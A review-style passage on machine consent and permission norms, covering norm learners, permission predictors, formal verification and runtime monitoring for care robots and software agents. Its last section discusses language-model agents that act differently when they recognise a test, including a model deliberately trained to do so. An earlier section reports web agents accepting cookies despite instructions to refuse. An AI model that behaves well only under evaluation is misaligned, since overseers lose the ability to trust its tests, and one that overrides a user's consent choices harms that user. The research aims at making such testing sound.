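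Using the patient's own agreement improves on using an expert's score, but it gives too little protection to a patient who only says, "Don't tell anyone I skipped it." Hooker and Kim hold that a preference is not a plan of action, so telling the supervisor wouldn't violate the patient's autonomy. The patient has still refused permission to share something private, and seems wronged if the system shares it anyway.

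The Andersons later built GenEth, a more general analyser of ethical dilemmas. In *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, Meier and Hein (2023) describe an algorithm that advises on a range of dilemmas in medical institutions. They note that hospitals had still not handed ethical decisions over to machines.

### Instructions from owners

An owner can tell a robot what it may do with their things. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns from such instructions and ran it on a Baxter robot. It stores general rules, permissions for particular objects, and the probability that each person owns each object. If somebody stops the robot from picking up a mug by saying "Don't, that's Casey's!", the robot can learn that the mug is Casey's, that it mustn't pick up this mug, and that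 it mustn't pick up Casey's things in general.

Each rule forbids an action under some condition, such as throwing away anything that someone owns. The robot assumes it may do anything the rules don't forbid. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, it is also 75% sure that it mustn't throw the wallet away. It obeys the rule if that probability is above a threshold the user sets.

When someone forbids an action on one object, the learner looks for a rule that covers that object and as few permitted objects as possible. When someone permits an action, it narrows any rule that wrongly forbade it. People can also state a rule directly, but the learner tries to narrow it to fit earlier examples. Tan and colleagues do this because "Don't touch my stuff!" may only mean "while I'm using it".

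That is sensible for belongings but dangerous for consent. Suppose a patient has let the robot touch their arm several times and then says, "Don't touch me." The learner would look for a narrower rule that still allowed it to touch the arm, even though the patient has probably withdrawn consent. Tan and colleagues say their system can't yet represent norms that involve time, such as those of borrowing, and standing consent also involves time.

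The simulation used to test the learner had 20 coloured blocks, 15 of which belonged to three people. Given the correct permissions for every block, the learner found rules that were right 99.5% of the time. Its rules were right 94.5% of the time with permissions for half the blocks, and 78.7% with permissions for a quarter. When the learner was also unsure who owned what, these figures fell to 88.9%, 84.2% and 76.1%. Allowing everything would have been right 58.3% of the time.

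In another test, the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to and was corrected after each mistake. It made about six mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. Learning from such mistakes is tolerable with blocks, but not for a care robot learning whom it may wash, because its mistakes would include washing people who object.

### Asking in each new place

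A robot can avoid some of these mistakes by asking first. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) took a Pepper robot to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens on a university campus. Pepper used its camera to guess what kind of place it was in, and was right 80% of the time. It then asked up to three randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to do things such as walk, watch or talk loudly. An experimenter typed the answers.

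Pepper stored each permission as an interval between 0 and 1. The lower number measures how far the evidence supports the permission, and the upper number measures how far the evidence leaves it possible. A single yes gave the interval [1, 1], and a single no gave [0, 0]. The experimenter said in one library that Pepper was not allowed to talk quietly, and in the other that it was. Together, these answers gave [0, 0.5].

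In the published results, each interval rests on only one or two answers. Pepper asked three questions in each of ten places, 30 in all, and learned about 24 combinations of an action and a kind of place. Six of those combinations have mixed intervals, which need two answers each, leaving one answer for each of the other 18. So every permission Pepper recorded as certain came from one answer, and every time it asked about the same action in two rooms of the same kind, the answers conflicted. "Library" was evidently too broad a category to settle whether a robot may talk there, and "patient who agreed to a wash yesterday" could easily be too broad as well.

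Pepper also recorded more support for a permission when a no followed a yes than when a yes followed a no. A no followed by a yes gave [0, 0.5], so the intervals of [0.5, 1] elsewhere in the results must come from a yes followed by a no. This may not matter much when the answers concern different rooms, but it would be backwards for one patient's consent, because a later no ends the permission.

### When the teacher is wrong

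Ayub and Wagner assume that the human answers correctly. In a demonstration by Tan and colleagues, one user claims an object and a second user tells the robot to throw it away. The robot refuses, but complies after the second user claims to be the object's only owner.

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that a machine that learns norms only from people needs luck to learn good ones, because bad teachers could just as easily teach it the opposite. Olson's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people it talked to on Twitter. It soon began posting abuse, and Microsoft took it down the day it was released.

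Olson addresses this by giving the machine a few very general moral axioms that later evidence can't override, such as one against harming others. The machine tries to justify each norm it hears by tracing it back to an axiom. If someone says it is fine to hit people, the machine can record that this person believes it without adopting the belief.

To test such a machine, Olson adapts a questionnaire that psychologists use to study whether people distinguish morality from convention. Researchers would train the machine on ordinary moral and social judgments, then on the same judgments reversed, with added exceptions such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop". The second round of training should change the machine's judgments about conventions, like what to wear to a meeting, but not about harm. In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus found that building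 moral axioms into a norm learner made it less vulnerable to hostile teaching.

Olson also raises the objection that the axioms come from the designers, so the machine still accepts them on somebody's word. Olson replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook, but takes the objection seriously. Axioms don't seem to remove the reliance on luck, but they do limit it to a few principles that people can examine in advance, whereas without them the machine would depend on whoever talks to it.

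"Don't touch people without their consent" could be an axiom, but a particular patient's consent can't be, because the patient can give or withdraw it at any time by saying so. The robot has to rely on what people say, so it matters who is speaking. A patient who says yes to a wash gives permission, but a visitor who says "she won't mind" only makes a claim, which may be false. A robot should therefore record who gave each permission, and accept consent only from the patient or someone with authority to give it on their behalf.

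*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) gives a method for working out what one person believes is permissible from a series of statements, even when the statements conflict. In one example, a program called SocialBot refuses to tell Jan what Karli likes because Karli believes that doing so is impermissible. The decision depends on the person the information is about, not the person asking for it. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) addresses how an agent can plan while such norms change.

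### Predicting permission from past choices

Even when everyone answers honestly, too many questions can annoy people. Ayub and Wagner expected this, so they limited Pepper to three questions per place. A software agent that books travel, pays bills and answers email could need far more permissions, and often nobody can list them in advance. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes an assistant that predicts what the user would decide.

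Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to help train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants said whether it could share particular data to complete particular tasks, answering "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". To predict these answers, the researchers gave a language model each person's earlier decisions and some facts about them, such as their age and trust in AI. They added suggestions from a second model, based on people who had made similar choices.

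| Earlier queries available for each person | Accuracy | Share of refusals that the predictor wrongly granted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

The 66.9% accuracy is lower than a program would have achieved by granting every request. Participants granted 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data, so that program would have been right 69% of the time. It would also have granted every request that people refused, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a system respects refusals.

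With the full history, the predictor's precision was 92.8%, so the user would have refused about one in 14 of the accesses it granted. But it granted 15.2% of the requests that users refused. Precision was high partly because these participants allowed so many requests. With the same error rates, precision would be about 85% for someone who refused half of all requests, and 58% for someone who refused 80%. Wrongly granted accesses would therefore make up a larger share of all granted accesses for the people who most wanted to keep their data private.

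Wu and colleagues also report 94.4% accuracy for confident predictions, but these cover only 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to decide the rest. Accuracy was above 90% for about a third of users, but only 49% for one whose choices varied greatly by context.

Wu and colleagues trained and tested the predictor only on the answers "always" and "never". On average, participants gave those answers to about 45% of requests and told the assistant to ask again next time for the rest. The reported accuracy therefore doesn't measure whether the predictor can identify when someone wants to decide for themselves.

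Past choices also include mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A predictor trained on these choices will repeat the mistakes on their behalf.

Some newer systems try to learn when to ask for permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes Hedwig, a system by Shukla and colleagues that uses developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent checks with them. People can also write their own rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. User-written rules blocked less overreach than asking users to approve each action or leaving the review to an AI model.

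### Whether predictions can replace prompts

Supporters of automation argue that frequent prompts don't produce real consent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the habit of approving without paying attention "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

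A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. Hyrax, a software site, reports that testers in Anthropic's comparison blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default on several plans. If the classifier blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

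These figures make a strong case that an automated reviewer can protect people better than constant prompts, but they don't show that people have consented to what it approves. An email to an old friend may be safe even if the user didn't want to send it. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Plans may contain more to object to, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention when a question covers something they care about. Asking fewer and better questions might therefore reduce fatigue without the need to predict the answers.

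Critics reply that even a correct prediction gives only hypothetical consent. Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Consent*, studied this with AI agents that browse the web for their users. Many websites ask visitors to accept or refuse cookies, which can track them. The agents usually took the easiest way past these requests, which was to accept, so websites received consent from users who may not have known they were being asked. Even when told to refuse all cookies, the agents accepted them in 14.4% of the trials in which they responded to the request.

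An earlier experiment, *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), found similar behaviour in older models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted cookies in all ten of their trials with a banner they could have ignored, while GPT-4o never did. All three refused every time the banner was openly manipulative. None opened the detailed settings, where a user might have allowed only some cookies.

The agents in these experiments weren't trying to predict what their users wanted, so the results don't count against a good predictor. They show what can happen when nobody designs an agent to respect consent. The 14.4% is the more serious finding because the agent accepted despite an explicit instruction to refuse. Hiding the decision also prevents people from seeing the agent's mistakes, which removes one reason for them to become more careful. In Wu and colleagues' study, the share of people who never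 chose "always" rose from 17.2% to 25.6% when the assistant asked for data it didn't need.

Both sides are partly right, because a reflexive click is weak evidence that someone has agreed, and predicting a person's choice doesn't show that they have made it. But a user can consent to delegation, for example by telling an agent to refuse all optional cookies or to share their calendar with travel sites without asking. The agent then has the user's permission and needs prediction only to work out which requests the instruction covers. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which the agent would handle routine privacy choices, pass unclear or risky ones to the user, and let the user review its reasoning.

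People must be able to withdraw this kind of delegation easily. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 research systems and five commercial agents, found that most of the commercial agents let users change or revoke permissions, but few of the research systems did. Yan's result is also a warning that the rules people write for themselves may protect them less well than a reviewer would, even if those rules express their choices. A designer could use both. The user's rules would decide what the agent may do, and an automated reviewer could block actions but never permit them.

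A wrong prediction can do harm even if it only leads the agent to refuse. Wu and colleagues' predictor turned down 87.5% of the requests for payment details that users would have granted. A care robot that never offered a wash because it wrongly expected the patient to refuse would neglect them. It is safer to use predictions to decide when and how to ask. A robot that washes a patient once a day can ask every time without wearing them out, so prompt fatigue doesn't justify guessing. But it could reasonably guess whether the patient wants the curtains open.

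## Checking what an agent has learned

If a robot keeps washing a patient who has said "stop", it may have misheard the word. It may have heard correctly but learned that only a second "stop" counts, or it may have learned the right norm but apply it only after finishing the current step. Even a robot that stops every time may be washing people who agreed only because somebody frightened them. These faults need different repairs, so an auditor has to ask four separate questions.

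| Question | Example of a fault | What helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot recognise the signals? | It hears "stop" as "soap" | Tests on real speech and gestures |
| Does it have the right norm? | It lets consent lapse after half an hour of silence | Questions on which rival norms disagree; checking the norm against set scenarios |
| Does it act on the norm? | It finishes its current task before stopping | Proofs about its program; monitoring at work |
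| Was the consent valid? | The patient feared losing lunch | Private interviews; records of what the patient was told |

### How much a clean record proves

The simplest check is to run the robot many times and count consent violations. If a robot violated consent in 1% of trials, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 trials without a violation. After 300 trials without a violation, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For n trials without a violation, the limit is about 3/n.

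If a robot washes patients without consent 1% of the time, that rate is too high. On a ward that gives 30 washes a day, it would mean about two washes a week without consent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no such failures. If developers then change the software, they have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested the old version. They also can't use the share of washes completed as a substitute. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a high rate of task success doesn't show that a robot kept to every constraint.

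The limit also applies only to situations like those in the tests, which is a serious problem for norms that involve memory. Suppose the caregiving robot has learned a reward machine that returns to "no consent" after 30 silent steps, so it abandons a patient who still wants care. In the robot's model, the patient is silent on 80% of steps, so the chance that any given 30 steps are all silent is 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800. If each test starts with a yes and continues for 30 more steps, 300 tests have a 69% chance of missing the fault. The 30-step runs in Kasenberg and colleagues' experiment could not reveal it, because at most 29 steps remain after a yes. Tests would be just as likely to miss a robot that forgot a "stop" after 30 silent steps and began washing again.

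Real patients may be much quieter than the simulated one. If a patient gives a signal on only 2% of steps, 30 silent steps follow a yes more than half the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). A fault that appeared in one test in 800 would then appear after most yeses. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) notes that consent may need renewing only every few days or weeks, while an agent senses and decides in fractions of a second. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 in a day, so a test of a few minutes covers very little of the time a consent may last.

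### Questions that separate rival norms

It is better to test an agent in situations where the correct norm and the faulty one lead to different behaviour. Random trials are inefficient because the two norms lead to the same behaviour in nearly all of them. A tester who suspects that the robot forgets, for example, needs only to say yes once, wait 30 steps and see whether it carries on.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out how to do this for robots that maximise a reward. They compare the result to a driving test, a short set of questions that a person could ask any robot. A robot passes if every behaviour that is best under its reward function is also best under the person's. Comparing the two reward functions number by number wouldn't work, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The test has to cover all of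 the robot's best options because if a robot's reward were zero everywhere, every behaviour would count as best, including the correct one.

Brown and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how many patients the robot has washed. Let Φ(s, a) be the discounted amount of each feature to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the person's best policy. The robot passes if its weights w′ satisfy

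$$w'\cdot\big(\Phi(s,a)-\Phi(s,b)\big)>0$$

for every state s, every action a that the person considers best there and every action b that they don't. Many of these conditions follow from others, so the tester can drop them. In one example, a robot had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. Two questions were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions. One asked whether it would rather reach the goal than wander further, and the other whether it would rather walk further than enter the water.

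The method can expose a robot that would override a patient's refusal for a large enough benefit. Suppose a robot gives each wash with consent a weight of 1 and each wash without consent a weight of −5. It would rather wash a willing patient than do nothing, and would rather do nothing than wash an unwilling one. But if washing one unwilling patient would free enough time to wash ten willing ones, it would do so, because −5 + 10 is more than zero. A tester would discover this immediately by asking about that trade-off, which might never come up in thousands of ordinary washes.

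The proof doesn't cover robots when a tester can observe only their actions. Brown and colleagues show that a tester can never establish exact alignment by asking about actions alone, since a robot that chooses partly at random might act differently the next time. They tried several shortcuts for choosing which actions to ask about, and some of these shortcuts were nearly always right in small grid worlds. They also built tests from people's preferences between pairs of driving manoeuvres. With a simulated person's preferences, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

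The main assumption is that the person and the robot describe the world with the same features. A robot that forgets a "stop" doesn't meet this assumption. It can prefer never to wash anyone without consent, and so pass every question about that preference, but still be wrong about whether consent stands. To catch this mistake, the tester has to describe what happened instead of using the word "consent": "The patient said stop 40 minutes ago and has been silent since. Do you start the wash?" Shehab and colleagues' method of looking for histories on which candidate machines disagree could help find such questions, but only if the faulty machine is among the candidates.

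Trinh (2022) later applied a similar idea during learning, in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The robot calculated a high-confidence limit on how badly it might perform, and used this to judge whether it had seen enough demonstrations. It could also ask for demonstrations from particular states. This would help a care robot decide whether to keep watching the nurses. But the robot calculates the limit from its own description of the world, so if that description leaves out something that matters to patients, the robot could be wrongly confident that it has seen enough.

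### Proving that a program follows its norms

When a norm is explicit, a computer can check every case instead of a sample. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe the most successful method, model checking. A model checker takes a model of everything the system could do and checks whether a logical property holds in every possible run. If the property doesn't hold, the checker can usually produce a run that violates it.

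The forgetting robot shows the advantage of an exhaustive check over testing. Its model has six states, its faulty machine has 31 nodes and the correct machine has two, so a computer has at most 6 × 31 × 2 = 372 combinations to examine, which it can do almost instantly. It would find the sequence of one yes and 30 silences however rarely patients produced it. This works only because the robot's memory is a short list of nodes. A recurrent network's memory can take far too many values to examine one by one.

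An early application to ethics involved an uncrewed aircraft that had to make an emergency landing. Its policy ranked harm to people as the worst outcome, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The possible landing sites were an empty field, an empty public road, a field with overhead power lines and a field with people in it. The checker considered every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports the general result that the agent chose a plan that broke a principle only when every other option was worse.

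Such a proof shows that the program follows its rules, not that the rules are right. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a smart home system that they helped to develop. It followed the principle of double effect, which among other things forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The developers assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because it uses electricity, and a value of 10 to people's safety. When a fire broke out in the dark, people needed the lights to find their way out. This made a bad effect the means to a good one, so the system applied its rules correctly and did not evacuate the house.

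Dennis and Fisher conclude that approval from the people affected isn't enough, since many of them would have missed this consequence too. They recommend also checking the rules against scenarios with a clear right answer. For example, the house should evacuate in any fire, day or night. A machine that learns its norms and stores them as symbols could repeat these checks after each change and alert someone when a new norm fails. A care robot could do this whenever it learned a patient's terms.

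Calinescu and colleagues found a similar problem in a consent rule for a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. If someone is lying on the floor, the robot must call for emergency support within four minutes, unless the person doesn't assent, in which case it must not call for a while. An automatic check of the whole set of rules showed that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, who can't assent, because the designers had treated the lack of a yes as a no. In the corrected rule, the ban applies only if the person is responsive, so the robot also needs a way to find out, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

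A second check found a conflict with the rule that the robot must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If a fire started while the ban on calling was in force, the robot would have to break one of the two rules. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. That removes the conflict, but the robot could then call for help only a minute after a conscious person had clearly refused it. An exception for smoke alarms would allow a longer ban, and the safeguard they describe for the running robot does give the smoke alarm priority. When the checker finds a conflict, people still have to decide which rule should give way.

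They also describe how a checker could find faults in the robot's design. For example, suppose engineers accidentally design the robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker produces a sequence of events in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, and the robot calls for help only five minutes later. The rule was right and the robot noticed the fall, so the fault lies entirely in how the robot acted on the rule.

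### What the proof assumes about perception

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, proved that their aircraft chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If it mistook a crowded field for an empty one, it could land there without contradicting the proof. More recent tools have the same limitation. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a checker that examines the actual program an agent will run, which removes the risk that a simplified model differs from the real code. But the paper's example of a property to prove is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal, which could be true even if the agent hasn't reached it.

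For consent, a checker might prove that whenever the program records a withdrawal, the robot stops. The proof wouldn't cover the earlier step, where a neural network decides whether a sound counts as a withdrawal. "That's enough" might mean that the patient wants the wash to end, or only that the water is warm enough. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a system guarantees some properties on the assumption that others hold. Here, the assumption is that the robot correctly labels what people say, and only tests with real people can support it.

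Designers can replace that assumption with a measured error rate, but an average rate may mislead. Suppose a speech recogniser misses 2% of all "stops". If each miss were independent, the chance of missing three in a row would be 0.02³, or 8 in a million. Now suppose a stroke has slurred the speech of 4% of patients, and the recogniser misses half of their "stops" and nobody else's. If all patients say "stop" equally often, the average is still 2%, but for these patients the chance of missing three in a row is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

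Păsăreanu (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, offers a partial remedy by building a separate model of perception for each kind of condition, based on how well the neural network performed on data from that condition. The method then calculates a limit on the probability of error as conditions change. The case studies were a system that guides aircraft on taxiways and a simulated small racing car. A care robot could similarly have separate error rates for clear speech, slurred speech and speech over a running shower. But somebody has to think of the conditions and collect the data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) identifies a fundamental gap in proofs of this kind, which don't show whether their assumptions hold where people use the system. It proposes measuring how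 well the model fits each new environment.

### Whether explicit norms make machines more accountable

Arnold and colleagues argue that machines with explicit norms are easier to hold to account than machines with learned rewards. They say that inverse reinforcement learning gives people no rule to look up or change, that its training is hard to retrace, and that it leaves the machine unable to give reasons. A robot in a queue might have to explain that it is waiting for a ticket, or how queues work, and copying people's movements wouldn't teach it to explain either. They add that the same norm can lead to different behaviour, as when one carer calls a nurse for someone in pain and another holds the person's hand. A machine that compared only the movements might treat the two responses as contradictory.

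The forgetting robot supports their argument. An auditor could see the countdown in its reward machine and delete it. If a neural network had the same fault, it would be hard to tell whether retraining had removed it or only made it rarer.

The smart home's developers could read every rule but still didn't foresee what the rules would do together, which limits the argument. Because the rules were explicit, the developers could trace the failure to its cause. Explicit rules seem to help more with finding and correcting faults than with preventing them.

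Explanations also need care when a machine has inferred its norms. Kasenberg and colleagues found that formulas could predict the behaviour of agents that followed no norm. A robot that plans its actions from such a formula can truthfully cite it as its reason for acting, but can't truthfully say that the nurses it watched follow it as a norm. An auditor should treat the two claims separately.

The contrast with rewards is also less sharp than it may seem. In Brown and colleagues' simplest case, a tester can read the robot's weights and verify its alignment with a single query. A reward machine is readable too, although it contains rewards. The most important question is whether people can read and change whatever controls the robot. Arnold and colleagues' case against rewards is strongest when the rewards are stored in large neural networks, but they support it with argument and small worked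 examples, not an experiment comparing how well auditors do with each kind of system.

Writing norms down also lets people argue about them before anyone uses the robot. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes, then asked experts to review them. One rule lets the robot share a patient's data on request unless the patient hasn't consented or the person asking lacks authority. One expert saw the exception as a legal requirement, while two thought it protected the patient's autonomy. The team also treated it as a legal requirement. The choice could matter if the law changed, because a designer who thought the exception was only a legal requirement might remove it, while one who thought it protected autonomy would not.

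### Monitoring the robot at work

A monitor checks what happens while people are using the robot, so testers don't have to foresee every situation. A program can do this by updating the status of each consent as things happen, following the life cycle that Apeiron and colleagues propose. A monitor with its own record of the patient's last signal would catch the forgetting robot the first time it forgot. In the robot's model, with one step a minute, the robot would first forget after about six days on average.

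A monitor can respond to a withdrawal of consent only if something detects it. If the robot's speech recogniser transcribes "stop" as "soap" and the monitor uses the same recogniser, the monitor will register that the patient still consents. It could then record the consent as honoured when the wash is finished. A second microphone and a different recogniser would help, provided they don't fail on the same patients as the first pair. A nurse could also review a sample of recordings, though the patients would have to consent to that too.

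Purposes are even harder to monitor, because the stated purpose may not be the real one. An operator might say that a robot records a patient's bedroom to detect falls, but also use the recordings to develop a product. The monitor could detect this only if it tracked that second use as an action. Apeiron and colleagues have not yet built their model into a real system or tested it with users.

De Sanctis and colleagues built a program that intervenes while the robot is working, because a monitor that only records violations helps future patients more than the current one. The program uses the current conditions to determine which of the nine rules apply, then sends the robot an instruction. In 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, it gave the correct instruction every time, taking 76 milliseconds on average. The 3/n rule puts its error rate below about 0.4% for cases drawn in the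 same way.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the program on a small wheeled robot. They simulated the robot's perception and supplied the conditions directly, so the tests didn't cover whether it could recognise a refusal. They separately showed a humanoid robot following one of the rules. The results are good evidence that the program applies its rules correctly and quickly. They acknowledge that the rules may be incomplete, in which case the robot could obey all of them and still behave unethically.

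None of this establishes whether consent was valid. Singh lists verifying agents with respect to consent as a problem for future research, and notes that most writing on consent examines violations after the fact, as a court would, while a machine has to decide before it acts. An operator can still gather evidence that the robot can't collect itself. Someone independent of the care home could ask patients in private whether they felt able to refuse. An auditor could also compare what happens to patients after they refuse a wash with what happens after they agree. If those who refuse then wait longer for lunch, others may be agreeing in order to avoid the wait.

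### Agents that can recognise a test

Tests of software agents built on language models have an extra weakness, because an agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that in that case, good behaviour in a finite set of tests can't identify what the agent has learned. Good behaviour shows only that the agent is one of many possible agents that would behave well in those tests, and some of those agents would behave differently elsewhere.

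To show that such agents can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when its input explicitly indicated an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the context only implied one. Santos-Grueiro produced this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is, but the paper also cites studies in which models adapted to being assessed. An agent may behave this way without intending to deceive anyone, because it has learned habits that depend on some feature of test questions. Its behaviour within the test can't show whether the cause is deception or habit.

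This weakens the statistical limits. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 30 of 300 clean trials are informative, and the upper limit on its violation rate when it doesn't recognise a test rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises every test, the trials set no limit. Testers usually don't know what share of tests an agent recognises. Santos-Grueiro still considers behavioural tests useful for finding faults, but argues that verifying more than behaviour in the tests would require information about what happens inside the model.

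Even without this problem, a small number of trials without misbehaviour may be weak evidence that an agent is safe. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes automated audits of behaviours from a four-step incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One model invented a scenario and simulated the surroundings, a second carried out the task, and a third judged whether the behaviour had occurred. The audits reproduced the misbehaviour from all four steps, but some steps took far more trials than others. An auditor who ran the same small number of trials for each step could have missed the rarer behaviours and wrongly concluded that the agent was safe.

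Language-model agents can also forget, much like the robot with the 30-step fault. Suppose a user tells an agent to ask before sending any email. The agent's only record of that instruction may be the text of the conversation. If its software shortens a long conversation to save space and drops the instruction, the agent could start sending emails without asking. Short tests wouldn't reveal this because they wouldn't trigger the shortening. A tester should include conversations long enough to trigger it, then check whether the agent still asks.

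It would be safer to store the instruction outside the conversation and have the email program refuse to send anything without the user's confirmation. That check would work the same way whether or not the agent remembered the instruction or recognised a test. Designers could also prove properties of the check, because it would be a short program with an explicit rule. It would work only if the confirmation came from the user, so the agent must not be able to supply it.
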